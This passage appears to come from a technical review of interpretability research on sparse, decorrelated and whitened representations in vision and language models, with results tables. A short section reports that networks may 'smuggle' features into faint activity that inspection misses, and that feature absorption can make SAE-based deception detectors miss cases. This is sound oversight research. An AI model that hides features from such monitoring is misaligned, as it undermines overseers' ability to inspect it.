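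The remedy is to pass the outputs through a ReLU, which makes them non-negative. Without it, the representations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero even though both units are active for both images, because the second unit's contribution cancels the first's. Non-negative outputs can't cancel this way, so their dot product is zero only if no unit is active for both images. Contrastive training pushes the dot products for unrelated images towards zero, so these images have to activate different units, and the code becomes sparse without a sparsity penalty.

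Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution has one unit per hidden class of images and is unique apart from the order and scale of its units. The proof assumes that two altered versions of a photograph are like independent draws from the same class, and that every class has at least one image belonging to it alone. As in Zhou and Klindt's theorem, non-negativity yields a result that decorrelation can't.

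About 90% of the units were zero for any given image, while the ordinary method left almost none at zero. The units were also less correlated, and the images that activated a given unit were more likely to belong to the same class. SEPIN estimates how much information about the image a unit carries that the other units don't. The gain in SEPIN was concentrated in a minority of the units. The average over the 100 best units rose from 0.0069 to 0.0387, but the average over all units hardly changed, from 0.0047 to 0.0048.

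Non-negative training did not reduce accuracy. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, a simple classifier scored 69.4% with non-negative training and 68.7% without it. After further training of the whole network, the scores were 79.2% and 77.3%. These scores come from the layer before the projector, as is usual, but the tests of selecting individual features used the projector's output. Discarding the projector may therefore remove the most readable units even if accuracy is preserved.

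No human observers took part. Agreement with class labels is a reasonable proxy, but it can underrate or overrate how recognizable a unit is. A unit that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and road crossings would score badly, though most people would recognize the feature at once. A unit could also score well by responding to a texture that closely tracks one class but that nobody would notice.

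### Asking people about sparse autoencoder entries

Colin and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of six vision transformers, with 38 entries active for each image patch. They then replaced the matching task with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants studied nine images that activated an entry, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image. They then either clicked where the entry should be active in a new photograph or described the entry in words.

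The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a click score of 50 is chance level, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same entry were.

| Network | Trained with | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
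| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

All six SAEs were equally sparse, so sparsity can't explain the differences, which most likely come from the underlying networks. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. A researcher's own sense that a feature is clear is evidently a poor guide to whether people recognize it.

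Colin and colleagues found no correlation between legibility and performance on other tasks. Networks had more legible entries when those entries were active in small, well-defined parts of an image, and when the network grouped things into the same broad categories as people. Agreement with people's finer judgements of similarity made no difference. These results give some support for a link between humanlike and legible representations, but with six networks it could easily be a coincidence. The study also didn't test the networks' original units, so it doesn't show how much the SAEs helped.

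### Checking entries against labels and random baselines

Experiments with people are expensive, so most researchers score SAEs automatically. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that several such scores could not distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. A popular measure of monosemanticity barely changed when they replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activity. A measure of how well the SAE preserves which images are close to each other was higher for the untrained SAE.

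Their alternative uses photographs that people have labelled with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, they find the entry whose activity best matches the label, as measured by the F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose 100 photographs show the attribute, and an entry is active for 80 photographs, 60 of which show it. The entry's precision is 60/80, or 0.75, its recall is 60/100, or 0.6, and its F₁ score is 0.67. An SAE may split an attribute between entries, or a more specific entry may absorb part of it, so they also allow up to three entries to share one attribute.

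A match like this could still be accidental, for instance if birds with striped bellies usually sit on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect, and scored whether the matched entries switched on or off as they should. The score was almost zero for untrained SAEs and for random activity.

Trained SAEs partly passed both tests. They all matched the attributes much less well than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the labels, so the networks held information that no small group of entries captured. In TopK, a common design, entries matched the bird labels better as the dictionary grew, up to a size of 2,048, but their response to the edited pictures peaked early and then dropped sharply. The larger dictionaries apparently contained more entries that correlate with an attribute without representing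 it.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the standard scores don't agree with one another either. The paper added a score adapted from work on language models. A language model reads captions of image patches along with an entry's activity on each patch, guesses what the entry responds to, and uses that guess to predict the entry's activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Shuffling the captions lowered it from 0.35 to about zero. In a small survey, the model's scores correlated at 0.62 with those of people doing the same task, but the survey covered only two entries and the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

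They tested three SAE designs on three networks and three image collections. Averaging the nine results for each design gives the following picture.

| SAE design | Share of entries active | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with a penalty on activity | 50% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 |

The sparsest design did best, but the middle one did far worse than the least sparse. The designs also differ in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of sparsity. Still, it gives no reason to expect the entries to become easier to read with each increase in sparsity.

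### Recognizable patterns in brain scans

Researchers can use the same tools on brain recordings to test whether sparse or independent components are easier to recognize than the original voxels. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) splits the fMRI activity in each visual area into patterns using PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and SAEs. The recordings came from eight people, who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. This is little data for such methods, so the researchers added about 120,000 responses that a separate model predicted for new photographs.

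They then listed about 1,300 visual concepts and used a vision-language model to mark which ones each photograph showed. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its most activating photographs that show the concept, and a pattern counts as interpretable if its best score is above 0.5. Scores for rare concepts are multiplied by up to two, so a pattern could pass with just over a quarter of those photographs showing the concept.

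The number of patterns that pass is very different from the number of concepts they cover.

| Method | Interpretable patterns (single run) | Concepts covered (average per person) | Concepts covered, measured fMRI only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 8,858 | 219 | 105 |
| ICA | 226 | 207 | 12 |
| Single voxels | 5,905 | 86 | 42 |
| PCA | 76 | 78 | 20 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 | 19 |

SAEs yielded nearly 40 times as many patterns as ICA, but the two methods covered almost the same number of concepts, and ICA covered more in three of the eight people. In a comparison of single runs, ICA covered slightly more of the list (18.1% against 15.7%) with far fewer patterns. Most of the SAE's extra patterns must therefore repeat concepts it had already found, even though the researchers had removed near-duplicates. The two methods found partly different concepts, and together they covered 250.

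SAEs have a much clearer lead on measured responses alone, with 105 concepts to ICA's 12. ICA seems to need the predicted data, which comes from an artificial model of the brain, so some of the concepts it finds may reflect that model rather than the brain. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, SAEs stayed ahead even with the predicted data included, by 51 concepts to 35.

Wasserman and colleagues also varied the sparsity penalty on its own, which few of the other studies did. With the longest dictionary, the share of concepts covered rose from 18.2% with no penalty to 25.0% with the strongest one, so the autoencoder, whose entries could not be negative, achieved most of this coverage without the penalty.

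Nobody asked people to judge these patterns, and the method favours features that are easy to put into words. In an area that responds to bodies, SAEs and ICA each covered about 15% of the list, but in V1 SAEs covered only 0.6% and ICA 1.9%. A neuroscientist can easily recognize the edges that sparse coding predicts so well in V1, but they would rarely be mentioned in a caption.

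## When the concepts themselves are correlated

Feathers and wings usually occur together. If one unit tracked feathers exactly and another tracked wings exactly, the two units would be correlated, so a fully decorrelated representation could not contain both. Many human concepts are correlated like this, so pressure to decorrelate units may push a network away from concepts people recognize.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that out of 100 pictures, 45 show something with both feathers and wings, 45 show something with neither, 5 show only feathers, such as a shuttlecock, and 5 show only wings, such as a bat. If each property scores 1 when present and −1 when absent, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The two light-sensitive cells in the earlier whitening example had the same statistics, so symmetric whitening gives the same weights:

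z₁ = 1.49 · feathers − 0.75 · wings

This unit's value is about 0.7 for a sparrow and 2.2 for a shuttlecock. Its correlation with feathers is still 0.89, but researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the images that activate it most, and here those would all show feathers without wings. The other unit would respond most to bats. People could learn to recognize "feathers but not wings", but they don't ordinarily use that concept.

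The distortion is serious only when the correlation is strong. At a correlation of 0.2, the weights would be 1.02 and −0.10, and the unit's value would be 0.9 for a sparrow and 1.1 for a shuttlecock.

### Face neurons and the β-VAE

The best evidence that pressure towards independence can produce units that are both brainlike and readable comes from faces. It involves the β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder with an adjustable pressure towards independent units. For each image x, an encoder gives every unit a mean μ and a noise level σ, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw z. Training maximizes the average of

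log p(x|z) − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second measures how far the noisy code for the image, q(z|x), is from a fixed target, p(z), in which all units are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single unit, the KL term equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A unit that doesn't depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its penalty is zero. A unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8. When β is large, the network uses only the units that most improve the rebuilt image.

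Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, trained 400 β-VAEs on 2,100 photographs of faces. They compared the networks' units with 159 neurons in area AM, a face-selective patch of inferior temporal cortex, recorded while two macaques viewed the same faces. They predicted each neuron's responses from all of a network's units, using a regression that sets most weights to zero, and scored how concentrated the remaining weight was on a single unit. Rotating the units changes this score but would not change the fit of a plain regression.

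The β-VAEs matched the whole population of neurons as well as small groups of those neurons did. They also beat PCA, ICA, an ordinary autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, two face classifiers and a hand-built model of faces. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, the β-VAEs' scores fell sharply, so the match was with individual neurons. Across all 400 networks, the score correlated at 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement that used no brain data.

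To test whether the units were readable, the researchers showed 300 people how a face changed as one unit's value rose, and asked them to choose what was changing from 17 options, such as age, smiling or "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% for the least clear of the 11 units to 71% for the clearest.

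That is clearly better than chance, but many units were still ambiguous. People sometimes split their votes between related labels, such as gender and hair length. In those cases, the unit may have mixed two correlated properties, or people may have used different names for the same change. The votes alone don't show which.

The comparison also slightly favoured the β-VAEs, because Higgins and colleagues chose 51 of them for their disentanglement but chose most of the other trained networks for how well they performed their own training task. But PCA and ICA also produce decorrelated units, and neither matched the neurons as well, so decorrelation was not enough to explain the result.

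### How narrow the face result is

The photographs were grey, centred and cropped, and showed faces from the front in normal lighting, without beards, hats or strong expressions. The neurons came from a small area and were chosen because they responded more to faces than to other things. A few properties can account for much of the variation in such a uniform collection. Photographs of whole scenes vary in many more ways, and nobody has shown a comparable match for them.

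The β-VAEs also captured only part of what the neurons represented. For about 10% of the neurons, one β-VAE unit explained more than half as much of the response as 50 units of the hand-built model did. The β-VAEs generally contained less information about the faces than most of the other models. Higgins and colleagues accept that a few units can't describe every way faces differ, and say the method needs many carefully aligned images to work well.

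*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) extended the approach to people. Human raters could interpret most of the model's units, which covered properties such as lighting, hairstyle and head rotation, and the units predicted fMRI recordings well. This makes the result less dependent on one species and one set of recordings, but the images were again of faces.

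### When training images contain the correlation

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested the objection by adding correlations to datasets of simple images. Their motivating example is foot length and body height, which are correlated, though people can easily imagine either one changing without the other.

They proved that a model with independent units cannot both match such data perfectly and give each property its own unit. If one unit controlled foot length and an independent unit controlled height, the model would generate tiny feet as often on tall people as on short ones. To reproduce the real distribution, it has to mix the two properties. This result goes further than Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which showed that independent units can mix properties but not that they sometimes have to.

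Träuble and colleagues then trained β-VAEs and five related methods. When two properties were strongly correlated, the networks typically used one unit for the main trend, in which both rise together, and another for deviations from it. For feathers and wings, the units would represent "birdlike" and "more feathers than wings". They cite a proof that VAEs tend to learn axes like those of PCA, which would explain the pattern.

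The table gives their score for how hard it was to separate the two correlated properties. Higher scores mean more mixing.

| Correlation in the training images | Object size and viewing angle | Orientation and position | Two joints of a robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

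The more correlated the concepts were, the more the networks mixed them. This held in all three datasets, but the effect was large in only one. The networks also still retained the information about the concepts. One network trained without certain combinations of size and angle could still reconstruct images of them, and its codes for those images continued the pattern of its other codes.

The representations still contained the information, so a little supervision could correct the axes. A linear regression on 100 labelled images lowered the worst score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single property worked better and often separated the properties perfectly, even though the pairs followed the same correlations as the rest of the data. The regression sometimes failed for properties without a natural order, such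 as colour.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated properties can't occupy independent parts of a representation, even when every training image is fully labeled. It proposes a training term that requires the parts to be independent only among images with the same value of a given property. Among animals that all have wings, for example, the part of the code for wings should not help to predict the part for feathers. The two parts can still be correlated across all animals, as wings and feathers are.

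### Range matters more than independence

An energy limit on units whose activity can't be negative does not distort correlated concepts in the same way. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such units separate the properties they encode. In their basic model, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the properties plus a constant. Training minimizes squared activity and squared weights, subject to the requirement that every property can be recovered exactly from the code.

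The constant has to be large enough to keep the unit from going negative. Suppose two uncorrelated properties, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1. Two separate units, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, need constants of 1 each, which add 1² + 1² = 2 to the average squared activity. If both properties can reach −1 together, a mixed unit needs a constant of 2:

s₁ + s₂ + 2

This adds 4, so using separate units gives the lower total. But if the properties never reach their lowest values together, and their sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1. That constant adds 1, so mixing gives the lower total.

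The best code therefore depends mainly on which combinations of values occur, rather than how often they occur. If every combination of extreme values is possible, the best code gives each property its own units, even if the properties are strongly correlated. An occasional shuttlecock (feathers without wings) and bat (wings without feathers) would be enough for this energy limit to keep feathers and wings in separate units, whereas whitening would produce a "feathers but not wings" unit from the same 100 pictures.

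Concepts in a hierarchy are harder to separate because one combination never occurs, such as a sparrow that isn't a bird. If half of all pictures show a bird and half of those show a sparrow, Dorrell and colleagues' condition fails, and the best code mixes the two concepts in at least some units.

In one dataset, removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed, which confirmed the theory's precision. Nonlinear networks followed the same trend. Removing the extreme combinations caused much more mixing than keeping them and adding a comparable amount of dependence.

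The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around, had conflicting results. In the first, rewards appeared only at fixed places, and they distorted the cells' firing patterns, so the cells mixed position with reward. In the second, rewards sometimes appeared at random, so all combinations of position and reward were possible. The patterns rotated but still encoded only position. When Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on similar tasks, units mixed position and reward only when every room had fixed reward locations.

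The theory's main weakness is that it assumes exact recovery, which gives very rare combinations as much influence as common ones. When Dorrell and colleagues let the model make errors, it ignored very improbable points, so a few shuttlecocks, which have feathers but no wings, might not be enough to make a real network represent the two separately. The exact theory is also linear and leaves out noise.

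The same work suggests that some units may look polysemantic because the observer has not thought of the right concept. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, with separate units for each object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units for the third responded to a mixture of those two.

### Separate directions in the monkey visual pathway

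The brain could also separate properties by using different directions of population activity rather than different neurons. Neuroscientists call this factorization. To measure it for one property, such as an object's position, they vary that property alone and calculate

factorization = 1 − (variance that falls in the directions used by other properties) / (total variance caused by the property)

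A factorized code for an object's identity also represents its position, but along directions that don't affect how identity is represented. An invariant code discards position, so its activity doesn't change when the object moves.

In macaques, object identity is more factorized from position and background in inferior temporal cortex than in V4. This separation seems to help with identifying objects. When researchers mathematically rotated the recorded responses so that the directions encoding identity overlapped more with those encoding position and background, a decoder became much worse at identifying objects, even though the neurons' average firing rates and covariances were preserved.

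Across 12 sets of recordings and behavioural data from monkeys and people, networks that factorized scene properties more strongly tended to match the data better. Invariance to background and lighting was also correlated with a better match, but invariance to an object's pose or the camera's viewpoint was not. These are correlations across existing networks, so they don't show that training a network to factorize would make it more brainlike.

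Factorization is different from decorrelation, and whitening can reduce it. Suppose one unit tracks feathers, another tracks wings, and their values have a correlation of 0.8. The two properties change activity in perpendicular directions, so factorization is 1. After whitening, adding feathers raises the first unit and lowers the second, while adding wings does the reverse. The two directions are now about 143 degrees apart, so factorization falls to 0.36. If a brain represents correlated properties along perpendicular directions, its activity along those directions must therefore stay correlated.

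### General features that fall silent

SAEs penalize activity rather than correlation, but related concepts cause problems for them too. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One entry appeared to represent "starts with S" and was active for most words that do. It was inactive for "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate entry for "short" was active instead, as in the earlier example of "elephant".

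The "short" entry had taken the place of the general one, which the researchers call feature absorption. It pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general entry did, but it was about five times as active on this word. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" entry, the entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Suppose that out of 1,000 words, 5 are "short" and 45 are other words beginning with S, and that each active entry costs 1. An SAE that uses both entries for "short" pays

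45 · 1 + 5 · 2 = 55

If the "short" entry also includes the "starts with S" direction, the general entry can switch off for that word, and the cost is

45 · 1 + 5 · 1 = 50

Both versions rebuild the activity exactly, but the less readable one has a lower penalty, so training favors it. In general, if p is the share of inputs with both features and δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average penalty falls by pδ. In small simulations, partial absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5% of its occurrences.

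Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs that were sparser or had more entries. Absorption makes it risky to rely on an entry to detect something such as deception, because the entry may look correct in every example inspected and still miss other cases.

Making the SAE smaller causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few entries mixes correlated features, because capturing two imperfectly can give a lower reconstruction error than capturing one perfectly. If two features tend not to occur together, the entry for one contains a negative amount of the other, much like "feathers but not wings". A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent mixing for some positively correlated features, but not for features that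 tend not to occur together or that form a hierarchy. Mixing was much worse in small SAEs, and some remained even with 65,536 entries.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason why hierarchies are difficult. A standard SAE entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out sparrows only if a flat boundary separates them from everything else. If the activity for sparrows lies in the middle of the activity for other birds, no such boundary exists. Requiring several entries to be active together can isolate the sparrows, but only if no other bird's activity lies among theirs.

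### Whitening before a sparse autoencoder

Whitening can still help people read a network when it prepares the data for sparse coding rather than serving as the final representation. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activity of two small language models, trained SAEs on the result, and reversed the whitening to rebuild the original activity. Olshausen and Field had similarly whitened their photographs before looking for sparse patterns.

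The table gives average scores, before and after adding whitening, for SAEs with a penalty on activity (ReLU) and SAEs that keep a fixed number of active entries (TopK). Higher scores are better.

| What the score measures | ReLU | TopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well one entry detects a known property | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading correlation by silencing entries | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
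| Silencing one category without harming others | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |
| Share of the activity's variance rebuilt | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
| Preserving the language model's predictions | 0.980 → 0.954 | 0.990 → 0.968 |

Whitening improved detection in both designs but made the rebuilding slightly worse. On the two silencing tests, it improved the ReLU design, but the small changes in the TopK design were not statistically significant. The increase from 0.021 to 0.098 is a 372% gain, but the whitened ReLU design still scores below the ordinary TopK one. All these tests are automatic, so they don't show whether people would find the entries easier to recognize.

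A simulation with two sparse signals suggests why whitening helps. The sparsest solution recovered the true signals only after whitening, because directions with large variance had previously distorted the search. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that whitening also eliminated "dead" entries, which never become active, at the start of training in every model tested. For most of the models, just subtracting the average activity did almost as well.

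The lower rebuilding scores may matter less than they seem to. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in a language model's activity. An SAE could rebuild 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction. When they removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, the most important entries were much more consistent across separately trained SAEs.

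Whitening also helps classifiers distinguish correlated properties. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple classifiers trained on a network's activity are biased towards directions with large variance, even when these reflect a misleading correlation. Whitening removes this bias. In the example of feathers and wings, it strengthens the difference between the two, which a classifier needs to recognize a shuttlecock. A classifier can use any combination of units, so whitening can help it even if the individual units become harder to name.

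### Concepts that fill several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit in one unit. The angle of a line or curve can be any point on a circle, so a network might represent it with two units, cos θ and sin θ. If all angles are equally common, these units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but neither can be understood without the other. Rotating the pair would change nothing important, because the concept is the whole circle. The units are still dependent, since cos²θ + sin²θ always equals 1, and a method that tried to make them independent would break up the circle.

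Ordinary SAEs handle such concepts badly because each entry has only one direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active, without restricting the directions within an active block. The method depends only on a block's overall strength, so the choice of axes within the block doesn't matter.

The first test of the method used artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other shapes. Individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for individual entries of an ordinary SAE. The next test used InceptionV1, an image classifier whose curve-detecting units each respond to a narrow range of angles. A single block covered the full circle of angles, which suggests that the separate detectors respond to parts of one larger structure.

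Fel and colleagues estimated how many dimensions concepts need by training blocks of different sizes on the vision transformer DINOv3. They divided each block's total variance by the variance along its strongest direction, which gives 1 for a single direction and 2 for an evenly filled circle. The average levelled off at about 3, even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions. Blocks also detected ImageNet categories better than single SAE entries did. But the estimate comes from one vision model and depends on how the method divides activity into concepts. Nobody tested whether people understood the blocks more easily.

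Language models have similar structures. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts with several possible values, describes work in which the days of the week form a circle in a model's activity. Researchers changed the model's predictions by moving its activity from one day's angle on the circle to another's.

Correlations between features may help create these shapes. Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features merge in some of their toy models. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages from the internet, where words are correlated as they are in real text. The networks' features formed clusters of related meanings and circular patterns like those in real language models. Earlier theories based on uncorrelated features had not explained these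 patterns. If correlations help produce a circle of weekdays, removing them from a representation may also remove the circular arrangement that makes it recognizable.

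## Language models trained to be sparse or decorrelated

Most of the networks described so far process images. With language models, researchers have mainly used sparse autoencoders, which leave the model unchanged. A few groups have instead changed how a language model is built or trained, hoping to make its own units and connections easier to interpret. They have tried limiting how many units are active at once, making activity patterns less alike, and removing most of the model's connections.

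A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Nearly all current models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while MLP layers process each token separately. Each unit in an MLP layer passes through a nonlinear function, so there is some reason to expect individual units to be meaningful.

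### Softmax linear units

The first large attempt changed that nonlinear function. In ordinary transformers of the time, each MLP unit's output depended only on its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the units of a layer compete. If x is the list of inputs to the units, the output is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax raises e to the power of each input and divides each result by their sum, so its values add up to 1. Each input is then multiplied by its softmax value. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same total squared activity, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), about a quarter as strong. A feature therefore keeps its strength if it has a unit to itself and loses most of it if it is spread over several. A decorrelation penalty doesn't favor particular axes in this way.

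On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer normalization step after the function, which rescales each layer's activity to a standard size. With this step, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models no more than 5% larger or smaller, and training slowed by less than 1%.

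To measure legibility, three members of the team examined 60 randomly chosen units from each model without knowing which kind of model a unit came from. For each unit, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had a minute or two to find a single rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest responses. Among models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 60% of the units in the modified models and about 35% in the ordinary ones. Some units were quite specific. One responded to numbers only when they counted people, and three others each responded to the word "die" in one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans).

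The gain was much smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers, from 33% to 42%. With 60 units per model, that difference of about five units could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to spot in two minutes, but they did not test this. The normalization step accounted for some of the improvement, since a 16-layer model with the extra step but the ordinary function scored about halfway between the other two.

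### Features hidden in weak activity

The layer normalization that restored performance may also have restored the superposition that the new function was supposed to discourage. Layer normalization removes differences in overall strength. If a feature is spread over many units, the softmax makes the whole pattern faint, but normalization makes it strong again before it reaches the next layer. A model can therefore keep some features in single, strongly active units and pack many others into faint patterns that someone looking only at strong responses would miss. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "smuggling" and concludes that constraining one part of a network may not stop training from favoring compression.

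Elhage and colleagues warned in the original paper that the change might have made some features harder to find, but they considered it worthwhile because they could understand more units than before. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A unit's strongest responses show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. Further experiments suggested that this is a poor predictor of whether it is monosemantic when less active, especially once designers optimize for the measure.

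In the blinded test, people could explain the strongest responses of more units, but this doesn't show that the model as a whole became easier to understand, and it may have become harder.

### A decorrelation term in preference training

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, tried decorrelation instead, at a later stage of training. They started from Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already learned to predict text. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. To the usual DPO loss they added

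0.0001 · ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

where z contains normalized activations from one MLP layer. They measured the effect as one minus the cosine similarity between activations for different inputs. This is a different kind of decorrelation from the one discussed so far, since it asks whether two inputs produce similar patterns, rather than whether two units rise and fall together.

The term improved the models' behaviour. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer met the criteria for three tasks: continuing a text without toxicity, reframing negative thoughts, and avoiding sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed with ordinary DPO and with the added term.

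| Model | Toxicity | Reframing | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

The decorrelation term raised all nine scores. An ordinary penalty on activity, which encourages sparsity, improved only five and beat the decorrelation term in only one case. The benefit of the decorrelation term depended heavily on which layer it was applied to, and the best layer differed between tasks.

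Yan and colleagues explain the gain as protection against overfitting. DPO can keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers by relying on superficial features of a small training set. More varied activity patterns should make the model more likely to use more of the information in the text. This explanation is plausible, and the term did slow the drop in decorrelation late in training, which they associate with overfitting. It would also explain how scores could improve without any unit becoming monosemantic.

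The evidence on legibility is much weaker. No one rated how easy the units were to interpret. Activity varied more across units after training with the added term, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of sparsity. They also listed the tokens most associated with prominent units. In a model trained on the toxicity data, these included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked" in the last layer, while those in the first layer were mostly meaningless fragments. But the lists come only from models trained with the added term, so they can't show that the term made the units clearer.

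The penalty also doesn't favour any particular axes because, as with ordinary contrastive methods, rotating the activation space leaves the cosine between any two inputs unchanged. If the units did become more monosemantic, something else in the model or its training must have been responsible.

### The case for inhibiting monosemantic units

Yan and colleagues were arguing against *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023), which had proposed the opposite treatment, suppressing monosemantic units. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that these units become less common as models grow, and that this decline helps explain why larger models perform better. If so, suppressing them in a small model might give it some of the advantages of a large one. They tested this while fine-tuning models of up to 88 million parameters.

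Yan and colleagues objected that monosemanticity does not consistently decline as models grow. By one indirect measure, based on each unit's incoming weights and bias, a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters was more monosemantic than one with 6.9 billion, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. They found no clear pattern in GPT-2 models either, and argued that comparisons between models are unreliable because the models differ in many other ways.

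The other side replied in 2025. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, used a different measure, which scores a unit's response z to one input as

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the unit's mean response and S² its variance. A response three standard deviations from the mean scores 9. They first checked the score on units that another method had already linked to features such as a text's programming language. These units scored much higher when their feature was present. They then looked at randomly chosen units in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the responses to each unit's favourite feature stood out less as the models grew.

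This makes the decline more credible, but the score measures how unusual a response is, not whether it has a single meaning. φ always averages about 1 over all inputs, so a unit can score highly on some inputs only by staying near its mean on most others. A unit that responded rarely and strongly to three unrelated things would also get high scores. The human ratings of ordinary transformers in the softmax study don't show a decline. People could explain about a third of the units in both the small models and the 64-layer one, though only by their strongest responses.

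Wang and colleagues then trained three Pythia models from scratch with a penalty on the highest-scoring 2% of units in two middle layers. They chose 2% because that level least often penalised a unit while it was responding to something other than its main feature. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on three sets of questions, compared with ordinary training. Dropout serves as a second comparison.

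| Model size | Penalty, no examples given | Dropout, no examples given | Penalty, five examples given | Dropout, five examples given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | +2.3% | −0.4% | +4.7% | +0.4% |
| 410 million | +1.7% | +1.7% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| 2.8 billion | +1.9% | +0.8% | +1.0% | +0.2% |

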